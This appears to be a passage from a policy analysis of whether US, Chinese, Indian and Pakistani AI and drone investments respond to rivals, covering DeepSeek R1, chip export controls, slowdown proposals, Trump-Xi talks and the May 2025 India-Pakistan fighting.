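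### The "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Six days later the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked the United States in October 1957. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

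Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and begun paying for science teaching across the country. It did nothing comparable after DeepSeek released R1. In the spring of 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, by more than half, though the White House said it would protect AI research.

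The largest American announcement of that winter was the Stargate project, in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to put up to $500 billion of private money into data centres over four years. They announced it at the White House on 21 January, one day after R1 came out. A project of that size takes more than a day to arrange, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

Technology companies were already planning to spend much more before R1 alarmed investors. Microsoft had set its plan of $80 billion at the beginning of January, before R1, and kept to it afterwards. Meta announced a large increase on 24 January, before share prices fell. Other companies announced increases after R1. On 4 February Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion in 2025, up from about $52 billion the year before, and two days later Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

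Governments less at odds with China also announced large AI investments. On 9 February President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and two days later the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Both timed their announcements for a summit in Paris, so R1 may not explain their plans either. If governments less involved in the rivalry were also raising their ambitions, the American increases are weak evidence of a reaction to China.

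R1 had a clearer effect on trade policy. Members of Congress from both parties called for tighter chip controls, and in April the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier rules, and it warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The licence requirement was probably the most direct American response to DeepSeek, but it doesn't count as AI spending.

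Yet in July the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again, and officials linked the decision to a trade deal. Chinese AI had not become weaker in those three months, so the restriction would have stayed in place if it had depended only on what China could do.

### China's answer to the chip controls

For years American officials had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the United States imposed broad export controls on advanced chips.

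The earlier policy depended on how advanced China's chips were, because American companies could sell China better chips whenever Chinese ones improved. Under Sullivan's policy, officials would withhold as much as they could regardless of China's progress. The government has since partly returned to the earlier policy. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

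China's main state fund for its domestic chip industry, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The 2024 round looks like a reaction to the American export controls, because it came 19 months after them and was by far the largest.

But the fund was already growing. It raised 47 per cent more in 2019 than in 2014, and the same growth again would have produced about 300 billion yuan in 2024. On that assumption, only 44 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion, of the 2024 round exceeded the existing trend. The estimate is crude because it rests on two earlier rounds, and the 2019 round may itself have been partly a reaction to the United States cutting off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and restricting Huawei in May 2019. But none of these measures can explain the 2014 round, because the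 Chinese government already wanted a chip industry before they were imposed.

There is better evidence that American policy changed what China buys. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that, a year later, licensed American chips were still not reaching China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

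Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company could do a year's computing for 100 million yuan on imported chips or 130 million on domestic ones. A buyer who cared only about price and performance would choose the imports. If the company chooses domestic chips only because Washington might cut off the imports, the extra 30 million is rival-directed. It is a response to the American power to withhold chips, and China would have less reason to pay it if the United States lost that power.

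Some of the extra cost may be ordinary industrial policy, since a government might protect its chipmakers to create jobs and exports. Bessent is not a neutral source on Chinese chips, because he speaks for the government that restricts them. A shift to domestic chips also does not necessarily raise China's total spending. As an earlier section described, Alibaba may build fewer data centres until its own chips are ready. The American controls may therefore have increased Chinese investment in chip factories but reduced investment in the computers that use the chips.

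### The action plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with a title about winning the race. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises this language as a zero-sum idea that comes from winner-takes-all capitalism and suits AI poorly, because AI needs cooperation between industries and cultures. China was the obvious opponent, but DeepSeek did not prompt the plan, which Trump had ordered on 23 January, four days before the stock market reacted to the company's R1 model.

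DeepSeek may well have influenced the contents of the White House's AI plan. The White House recommended encouraging American open-weight models and testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions, and both proposals make more sense after a popular Chinese open-weight release. Proposals to check where advanced chips end up and to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies also depend on China. But much of the plan concerns faster building permits, training for workers and wider use of AI in government, which an American administration might want even if China had no AI industry.

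The plan contained more than 90 policy recommendations but no new money, since only Congress can provide that. Its most immediate effect on investment was probably through permits. On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up approval of large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of power. Companies may have built sooner as a result, but it is hard to know how much sooner, or whether Trump would have signed the same order without China.

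The Pentagon later requested $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress seems unlikely to approve it. So in both American episodes, the government changed its rules and language much more than its budget.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the race between the United States and China is largely a fiction that people in the West promote, and that the real contest is between American companies. He has a strong case. Private companies pay for most American AI, and few of their customers would leave if China stopped competing. These companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build quickly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning, is preparing to sell shares to the public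 and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

Many of China's official goals also have little to do with American capabilities. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Better American models would not change those targets. Chinese developers also publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, including Americans. Beijing is using open-source AI to win friends abroad, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A government that believed it was racing to build a decisive weapon would have good reason to stop these releases.

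In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for an Austrian research institute and the Austrian defence ministry, Späth (2026) also rejects the idea of a race. He focuses more on which countries control the bottlenecks in chip production and which depend on them. Countries can use such dependence against each other without racing towards the same goal.

Other observers think rivalry drives Chinese policy, and they can answer most of these points. In 2017 the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country can only become the world's leader by overtaking the current one, so the adoption targets may be steps towards doing that. Publishing models may be a sensible way for a country short of chips to compete, because it takes customers from American companies at little cost. China would also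 have good reason to hide any programme to build superintelligence. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo that China needed to be self-reliant in AI, and the Chinese army has been asking companies for software that can find submarines, probably American ones.

The evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh on how much the two countries spend, since the growth in American data centres is easy to explain without China. But it favours his opponents on what China buys, because Chinese companies' preference for domestic chips is hard to explain without the United States. His opponents may also be right to suspect a hidden superintelligence programme, but the absence of evidence for one does not support their suspicion.

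A mistaken belief in a race can also become partly true. American officials who believed in the race cut off China's supply of advanced chips, which gave China a real reason to build its own. American officials can then cite the new chip factories as proof that China is racing. Schmid and colleagues similarly argue that nationalist talk of a race helps create the situation it describes. If they are right, the link between the two countries' AI investments may have grown stronger since 2022, even if it began with a mistake.

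### Race talk as a political argument

According to Schmid and colleagues, politicians may talk about an arms race to protect their country's lead or to draw attention to gaps in its skills, while researchers and companies appeal to nationalism to win funding and political support. Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws and to protect their use of copyrighted material for training. It warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and Americans did not, the race would be "effectively over".

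OpenAI would have benefited from both policies even if China had no AI companies. A company that would oppose a rule anyway is citing its rival to support its case rather than reacting to that rival. This supports the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments and companies use the race to put off binding rules. However, a self-interested argument can still be true. If copyright law did make American models worse than Chinese ones, competition with China would give the government a reason to change it.

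Appeals to competition with China don't always persuade Congress. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

People who want more government involvement also cite China. The 2021 commission cited it to ask for research money, and members of Congress cited it to demand chip controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supports regulation but worries that if democracies don't build AI, authoritarian powers will have it to themselves. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. People on opposite sides of the argument over regulation talk about the race, so such talk is poor evidence of why anyone invests.

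### Offers to slow down

If American developers are racing because of China, we would expect them to be more willing to slow down when China does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

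Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each party makes the same choice whatever the other does. The table uses invented payoffs to compare this with a situation in which a party's best choice depends on what the other does.

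| One country's choice | Payoff if its rival slows down | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is worth only 2 | 2 | 1 |

If winning is worth 4, the country should race whether or not its rival does, and it would slow down only under an enforceable agreement. If winning is worth 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own AI, the country should do whatever its rival does. Without enforcement, its offer to slow down if the rival does is sincere only when winning is worth less than 3.

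The signatories appear to think that companies would slow down if they could do so together. But they mention companies and countries in the same sentence, so it is unclear from the letter whether American developers fear China or one another more. They signed as employees and could not commit their companies, let alone a government.

Amodei's proposals in September are more specific, and depend on China to different degrees. He first wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else, though the promise concerns safety checks and not how much the company invests. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, he wants democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

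Amodei believes that coordination would let developers slow down without giving up the American lead. How long they could do so depends on the size of that lead. If China keeps up its pace while American developers slow theirs by a fraction f, a lead of G months lasts for

G / f

months. With a lead of six months and a slowdown of a quarter, China would catch up after two years. With a lead of three months it would catch up after one.

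Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger. But Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart, so a delay of a year or more would erase the American lead unless China slowed down too. China might slow down involuntarily if its developers learn much of what they know from American models or if chip controls hold them back. Otherwise, how much caution Amodei considers safe depends directly on Chinese capabilities. His argument about pace is therefore directed at a rival, even though his company also has strong commercial reasons to invest.

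China called the idea of a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. This doesn't show whether China would slow down on equal terms, because Amodei had promised to preserve the American lead, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it there. China could therefore have rejected the idea even if it were investing only because the United States was.

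In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation that would include outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Congress could pass such a law without Chinese agreement. Amodei is evidently willing to accept some delay even if China doesn't reciprocate, although 90 days could use up much of a lead of only a few months.

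### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, but neither publicly offered to invest less if the other did. Talks in Beijing in May about AI safeguards ended without a signed agreement, as Stan reports. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides established a regular dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

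Trump and Xi both rejected calls from American technology companies to slow down, Al Jazeera reports in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This suggests that he thinks about pace relative to other countries, but it could also be a convenient reason to avoid rules he dislikes. Both presidents might have rejected a slowdown even if neither cared what the other did, because they expect AI to make their countries richer.

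Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

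Such an agreement could prevent an accident, but it wouldn't limit how many chips, models or drones either country can buy. A government could sign it whether or not its AI programme was aimed at the other country. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That reason to invest is openly directed at a rival, though Bessent was describing spending that private companies control.

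Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A restriction on renting to customers from one country is better evidence of rivalry than any of the public statements in Shenzhen. The timing is harder to interpret, because the department acted after a scandal at Nvidia and may have been responding to American politics as much as to Chinese AI.

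### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that developers had already published, and later open-source releases would go through a simpler licensing process.

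The Chinese draft resembles American policy, and China may have copied the idea or wanted something to bargain with. But the American chip rules single out China, whereas the draft would apply to exports in general. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. China might also want to stop successful AI companies from moving their technology overseas, and it could have that motive even if it had good relations with the United States.

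The draft would also allow Americans to download many Chinese models, so it is weak evidence that China regards its AI as a weapon to keep from the United States. The licensing decisions will be better evidence than the list of technologies. If officials regularly refuse American buyers while approving similar exports to other countries, the controls will be directed at the United States in practice.

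## Does the competition carry on to India and Pakistan?

In the nuclear chain, India responds to China and Pakistan responds to India. In AI, India and Pakistan clearly respond to each other over drones, but their civilian programmes have other motives, mainly economic development and the fear of depending on foreign suppliers. China affects both countries, though often as a seller or a source of free software rather than an enemy.

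### India's civilian programme

In March 2024, the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the country's main civilian AI programme, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion) over five years. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, sets out plans for at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, along with Indian models, datasets, courses and money for start-ups.

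The announcement gives growing demand from Indian start-ups and researchers as the reason for the chips. It mentions "tech sovereignty" and competitiveness but no rival, and it does not base the figure of 10,000 on anyone else's total. In December 2024 a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that the mission was meant to bring "AI for All" and make India a global leader. Aiming for global leadership implies a comparison with other countries, but not with any particular one.

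The Indian government has spent far less than it planned. The table combines figures from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) and Outlook Business's *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*.

| Financial year | First budget (₹ crore) | Revised | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | not in these sources |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | not in these sources | not in these sources |

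The latest figures for the first three years add up to about ₹1,819 crore, or 18 per cent of the five-year total. The number of chips has grown much faster. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), companies have supplied more than 38,000 GPUs under the mission, and the government is seeking another 10,000. The suppliers pay for the chips and the government mainly subsidises their use, which helps explain why the programme grew while its budget went unspent.

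India is not trying to match American or Chinese spending. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts US investment at about fifty times India's. Information technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wants India to become the world's capital of AI applications, especially in farming, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

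### What changed after DeepSeek

India seems to have reacted quickly to DeepSeek's R1 model. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the release, Vaishnaw said that within about ten months India would build its own foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Two days later the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the IndiaAI Mission, nearly four times the amount first budgeted the previous year. *AI Mission to Take Off with Fresh Allocation* (Grover, 2025) described plans for a domestic model "on the lines of US and China".

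Most of this was already under way. The cabinet had promised Indian models ten months before R1, and the government had opened its tender for GPUs in August 2024. The ₹2,000 crore is close to a fifth of the mission's total, about what an even split over five years would give. The finance ministry had also begun isolating its budget staff, as is customary, on 24 January, three days before R1 alarmed investors. DeepSeek probably hastened the announcement of an Indian model and gave it a deadline, but there is little sign that it changed the amount of money.

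R1 also seems to have inspired Indian officials more than it frightened them. According to *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they spoke of repeating DeepSeek's low-cost success in India, a lesson they could have drawn just as well from a French company. Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would let Indians use them without sending data to China. The finance ministry was warier and told its staff to keep both China's DeepSeek and America's ChatGPT off office computers.

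The government then became less ambitious. In January 2026 Vaishnaw said that smaller language models could meet many needs without expensive, energy-intensive systems, and the next budget halved the mission's allocation to ₹1,000 crore. Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the Indian AI company CoRover, points out that this is still more than the ₹800 crore the government used the year before. Chinese models improved that year, so a budget that followed Chinese capabilities should have risen faster.

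India continued to pursue its own models. By August 2026 the government had chosen to support 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Takshashila reports that such projects have received over 85 per cent of the mission's computing subsidies, which total more than ₹1,100 crore.

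### Depending on a friend

A decision by the United States about AI had a clearer effect on India in June 2026. The American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its latest model. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control to limit the damage from any future restriction.

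Indians had been arguing about this danger for some time. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts Nandan Nilekani, a technology entrepreneur who wanted India to excel at using AI, with Vivek Raghavan of the Indian developer Sarvam AI, who had warned of "technological colonisation". The American order strengthened Raghavan's case. According to Prokerala's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026), the brokerage Bernstein then called AI "the next fighter jet" and warned that Indian companies might have to use models one or two generations behind those available in the United States and China.

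The fighter-jet comparison wrongly combines two motives. India worries about Chinese jets because China might use them against India, but about American models because the United States might stop supplying them. India and the United States are military partners, and in 2024 India agreed to buy 31 large American drones, but even a friendly supplier can be unreliable. The order covered foreigners in general, and in August 2025 the United States had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Indian goods during a trade dispute.

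Suppose, using invented numbers, that India would lose 100 if it were cut off from American models, that it puts the chance of this at one in five, and that it could build an alternative for 15. The expected loss is 20, so building is worthwhile. This calculation doesn't depend on the strength of the Chinese army. Now suppose China publishes an open-weight model good enough to make up half the loss. The expected loss falls to 10, so India should no longer build. Chinese progress in AI would therefore lead India to invest less, whereas Chinese progress in weapons would normally lead it to invest more.

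The substitution has limits, because a government that keeps DeepSeek off its office computers is unlikely to run its tax system on a Chinese model, and Chinese developers may stop publishing their best work. Distrust of China can therefore be one of India's reasons for wanting sovereign AI, but its other reasons would remain if that distrust disappeared.

India is one of many countries making this calculation. Bego finds that governments are seeking trusted alternatives to foreign AI even when these cost more or work less well, and expects friction as Washington and Beijing defend their own companies' markets. An American official would be wrong to read India's plans as hostile, since they are a precaution, but American companies might still lose sales.

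The dependence goes beyond models. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) lists foreign computing, software frameworks and AI platforms as weak points. The government website Digital India says GPUs come mainly from one country, which it does not name. India is trying to reduce its reliance on American models partly by buying American chips. A 2026 tender sought up to 15,000 GPUs and named Nvidia's B100 and B200. Vaishnaw has said India can see a way to make its own chips, at least for inference, which is running a model after training.

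In July 2026 the cabinet also approved Semicon 2.0, a programme for the chip industry worth ₹1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion rupees), about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) lists the official reasons as economic growth, technological leadership and national security through resilient supply chains. The approval came only a month after the American order, but officials had evidently been considering a second chip programme for over a year, since Grover noted in February 2025 that the new budget contained no money for one. "Resilient supply chains" could refer to China as easily as to the United States, because India buys many electronic components from China.

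### Pakistan's AI policy

Pakistan approved its first national AI policy in July 2025, two months after its armed forces fought India's. Salman (2025), who chaired the drafting committee, writes in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* that the armed forces helped draft it, along with companies, universities and civil society. If Pakistan had designed the policy as an answer to India, its text would be a natural place to look for signs of that.

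The *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) of Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom does not mention India or China. Its aims are economic growth, better public services, a skilled workforce and less dependence on imported technology. The ministry wants AI to help detect cyberattacks but names no attacker. It also suggests publicising the success of countries with similar populations and problems, without naming them. These might include India, Indonesia or Bangladesh.

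The policy has no total budget. Its main source of money is a National AI Fund, which is to receive at least 30 per cent of the research fund of Ignite, a state body that telecommunications companies pay into. The National AI Fund should grow when those companies earn more, whatever India spends. The policy also calls for at least 400 AI projects a year, with up to one million Pakistani rupees for each. Fully funding 400 projects would cost 400 million rupees, or about $1.4 million. Other targets include training a million information technology graduates by 2027. The ministry wants a national network of AI computing centres but does not say how many chips the network needs.

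Pakistan published a draft of its AI policy in May 2023, ten months before the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission and two years before the fighting, so it was not simply following India's programme. Both governments may have been responding to the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

On 25 May 2025, two weeks after the ceasefire with India, Pakistan set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The finance ministry said Pakistan had surplus generating capacity and wanted to earn money from it. That is a convincing reason to attract data centres with or without a war, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Pakistan was reacting to the conflict.

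Pakistani Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's promise in February 2026 to invest $1 billion in AI by 2030 is a better candidate for an investment aimed at a rival. The sum is close to the original cost of the IndiaAI Mission, although Pakistan's economy is about a tenth the size of India's. Sharif also announced it a week before India hosted a global AI summit, and Pakistan may well have wanted to avoid being overshadowed. But governments like round numbers, so the similar sums may be a coincidence, and the promise may not lead to spending. The case would be much stronger if officials had calculated the sum from India's programme.

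### Drones and targeting since May 2025

The two countries' armed forces are much more clearly responding to each other. During four days of fighting in May 2025, both used large numbers of drones. India's government acknowledged using loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and Pakistan displayed the wreckage of Israeli-made Harops. A Harop can home in on a radar's signals by itself, or an operator can choose its target through a camera, so it is partly autonomous. But it does not depend on the kind of AI trained in large data centres.

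India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night, and Pakistan said it had brought down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. Both governments had reason to exaggerate these numbers.

India has made larger claims about AI than Pakistan has. It described Akashteer as an AI-driven network that combines radar data and helps assign weapons to incoming threats, and said it had stopped every incoming projectile. But on 10 May Indian officers had acknowledged limited damage at four air bases, so the claim cannot be true of the whole air defence. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said the army had used 23 software applications in the operation and that its AI-assisted analysis was about 94 per cent accurate. Outsiders cannot tell what this figure measures without the data behind it, because a system could identify trucks correctly 94 per cent of the time and still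 be poor at finding hidden missiles.

The best-documented use of generative AI was propaganda. Fact-checkers identified a fake video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit losing two aircraft. Some Indian news outlets repeated it, but nobody has shown that either army made it.

Both countries spent more after the fighting. In June 2025 India's defence ministry announced 13 emergency contracts worth ₹1,982 crore for loitering munitions, body armour, vehicles, and equipment to detect and stop drones. The contracts cost nearly as much as the IndiaAI Mission's first annual budget. Also in June, Pakistan raised its defence budget by 20 per cent while cutting total government spending, and India raised its own by 15 per cent the following February. Both increases probably exceeded Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but for only one year, and they also paid for aircraft, missiles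 and salaries.

Officials in India and Pakistan each cite the other country. Reuters reported in July 2025 that India planned to give drone makers about $234 million over three years, partly to counter a Pakistani programme supported by China and Turkey. India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, said both sides' heavy use of drones had taught India that it needed to build up its own industry. General Anil Chauhan, who heads India's armed forces, described Pakistan's use of drones in May and warned against relying on imported technology. In September, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time, plainly meaning India.

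This investment is rival-directed because a rival prompted it, and perhaps also because the rival's forces determine its size. Drones differ from the short-range nuclear missiles that India did not respond to, because a defender has to stop each drone. If India needs 1.5 interceptors per drone, it needs 600 against 400 Pakistani drones and 1,200 against 800. Jamming would weaken this connection because it can stop many drones at once. Neither government has published such a calculation, but by this reasoning India's requirements depend more closely on Pakistan's numbers than they do for nuclear retaliation.

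The fighting was also a common shock, because both armies learned the same lesson from it at the same time. Pakistan announced a new rocket force in August 2025, within about two days of Prime Minister Narendra Modi announcing Sudarshan Chakra, an air-defence programme meant to protect important sites across India by 2035. The announcements were too close together for either programme to be a response to the other, and both look like responses to the fighting in May. But Modi recalled Pakistan's missile and drone attacks in the speech announcing Sudarshan Chakra, so the effects of the shock and the rivalry are hard to separate.

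It is unclear how much of this is AI spending. Well before the fighting, India decided to set aside ₹100 crore a year, a small sum, for its Defence AI Project Agency. Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020 but publishes no comparable budget. Even a full list of purchases would not show how much either country spends on AI, because a drone that flies a pre-set route contains little AI, while the same model with new software may contain a good deal.

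### China as a threat and as a supplier

China influences Indian military planning. South Asian Voices quotes an Indian army chief, M. M. Naravane, saying in 2020 that the army had concentrated on the western border for years and now had to shift towards the northern one. It is much harder to find an Indian AI purchase made in response to a particular Chinese AI system. There is therefore good evidence that China shapes India's decisions about troops and missiles, but its influence on India's AI investments is mostly inferred.

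China's role in the May fighting was more concrete. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of India's army, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments and had treated the fighting as a laboratory for its weapons. The first charge is an Indian claim, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission later agreed that China had used the conflict to test and advertise its weapons. According to SIPRI, China supplied 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports from 2020 to 2024. China also launched several observation satellites for Pakistan in 2025, and better images could improve targeting.

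A Chinese advance in drones can affect Pakistan first, and then India through Pakistan. Suppose Pakistan has a drone budget of 100 and Chinese progress cuts the price of a drone from 1 to 0.8. Pakistan can now buy 125 drones instead of 100, and India has to defend itself against the extra 25. In this example, China's advance helps Pakistan and threatens only India. The drone subsidies that Reuters reported fit this pattern, since Indian officials were worried about Pakistani drones made with foreign help.

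Turkey is not in the nuclear chain, but Reuters reported in May 2025 that Pakistan was assembling drones with the Turkish company Baykar. India identified some of the drones it shot down as Turkish, and many of India's most capable drones are Israeli designs. If Turkish or Israeli engineers improve a drone, the military balance in South Asia may change without any advance in China or the United States.

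India's response also depends on Chinese parts. Reuters reported that Indian drone makers use Chinese magnets and batteries, although the armed forces forbid Chinese parts in military drones. In early 2025 the army cancelled orders for 400 drones because they contained such parts. An Indian programme to counter Chinese-supplied Pakistani drones could therefore increase Indian purchases from China, at least until Indian factories can make the parts.

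American companies supply India with money as well as chips. In late 2025 Google announced a $15 billion data-centre project in southern India, and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in the country. Together these plans are worth about 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's original budget. They increase computing capacity on Indian soil, but an order from the American government might still interrupt it.

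Software reaches both rivals even more easily, since Indian and Pakistani engineers can download the same Chinese open-weight models. Pakistan's policy encourages companies to use open-source AI and public clouds. A Chinese release may therefore strengthen both countries without making either feel it has to catch up with China, though each might worry about how the other will use it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. It is doubtful that this is the first time, because in the 1971 war the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China favoured Pakistan. The present alignment is not clear-cut either. During the 2025 trade dispute, American tariffs on Pakistani goods were less than half those on Indian goods. Neither country can be sure that its current supplier will still supply it in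 the next war.

### Applying the middle-state test

The middle-state test requires a case in which India held back for its own reasons, to see whether Pakistan then did the same. The closest case is India's civilian AI budget. India planned to spend ₹2,000 crore in 2025–26 but later expected to spend only ₹800 crore, and the shortfall had no obvious connection with China or Pakistan. Pakistan still approved its AI policy that year and promised $1 billion within days of India publishing the lower figure.

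This is modest evidence against a civilian chain. India probably did not plan the spending as a response to China, since most of it began before DeepSeek's success. Pakistan might have been reacting to India's grand announcements rather than its accounts, which few people read, and it may never spend the $1 billion. The results fit a common shock better than a chain, since both governments had reason to want AI for development and could have thought of it independently.

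There is also no clear case of the competition passing from the United States through China to India. The American order of June 2026 affected India directly, through a loss of supply, and not through anything China did. DeepSeek's success might be a better example if American chip controls had forced its engineers to be more efficient and their methods had then encouraged India to build models. Even then, India would have been taking up a good idea and need not have felt threatened.

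There is no comparable military case. India did not hold back after May 2025, so nobody can observe how Pakistan would have responded to Indian restraint. China's direct sales to Pakistan would also make any response hard to interpret. If India cancelled a drone programme and Pakistan still bought more drones, an analyst would not know whether Pakistan was ignoring India or taking advantage of a Chinese discount.

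Neither India nor Pakistan publishes a full account of its spending on military AI, and outsiders do not know which purchases each had planned before May 2025. China does not publish what AI it supplies to Pakistan or on what terms. Dated contracts would show whether orders rose after a rival's purchase or were already under way before it, and separate figures for Chinese exports would show how much of Pakistan's growth in military AI came from China.

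India's next civilian programme may provide some evidence sooner. Athrady reports in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* that Vaishnaw has announced a second, better-funded AI mission. If the mission's budget refers to Chinese capabilities, and Pakistan then revises its own plans while similar countries do not, that will be better evidence of a civilian chain than the current programmes provide.
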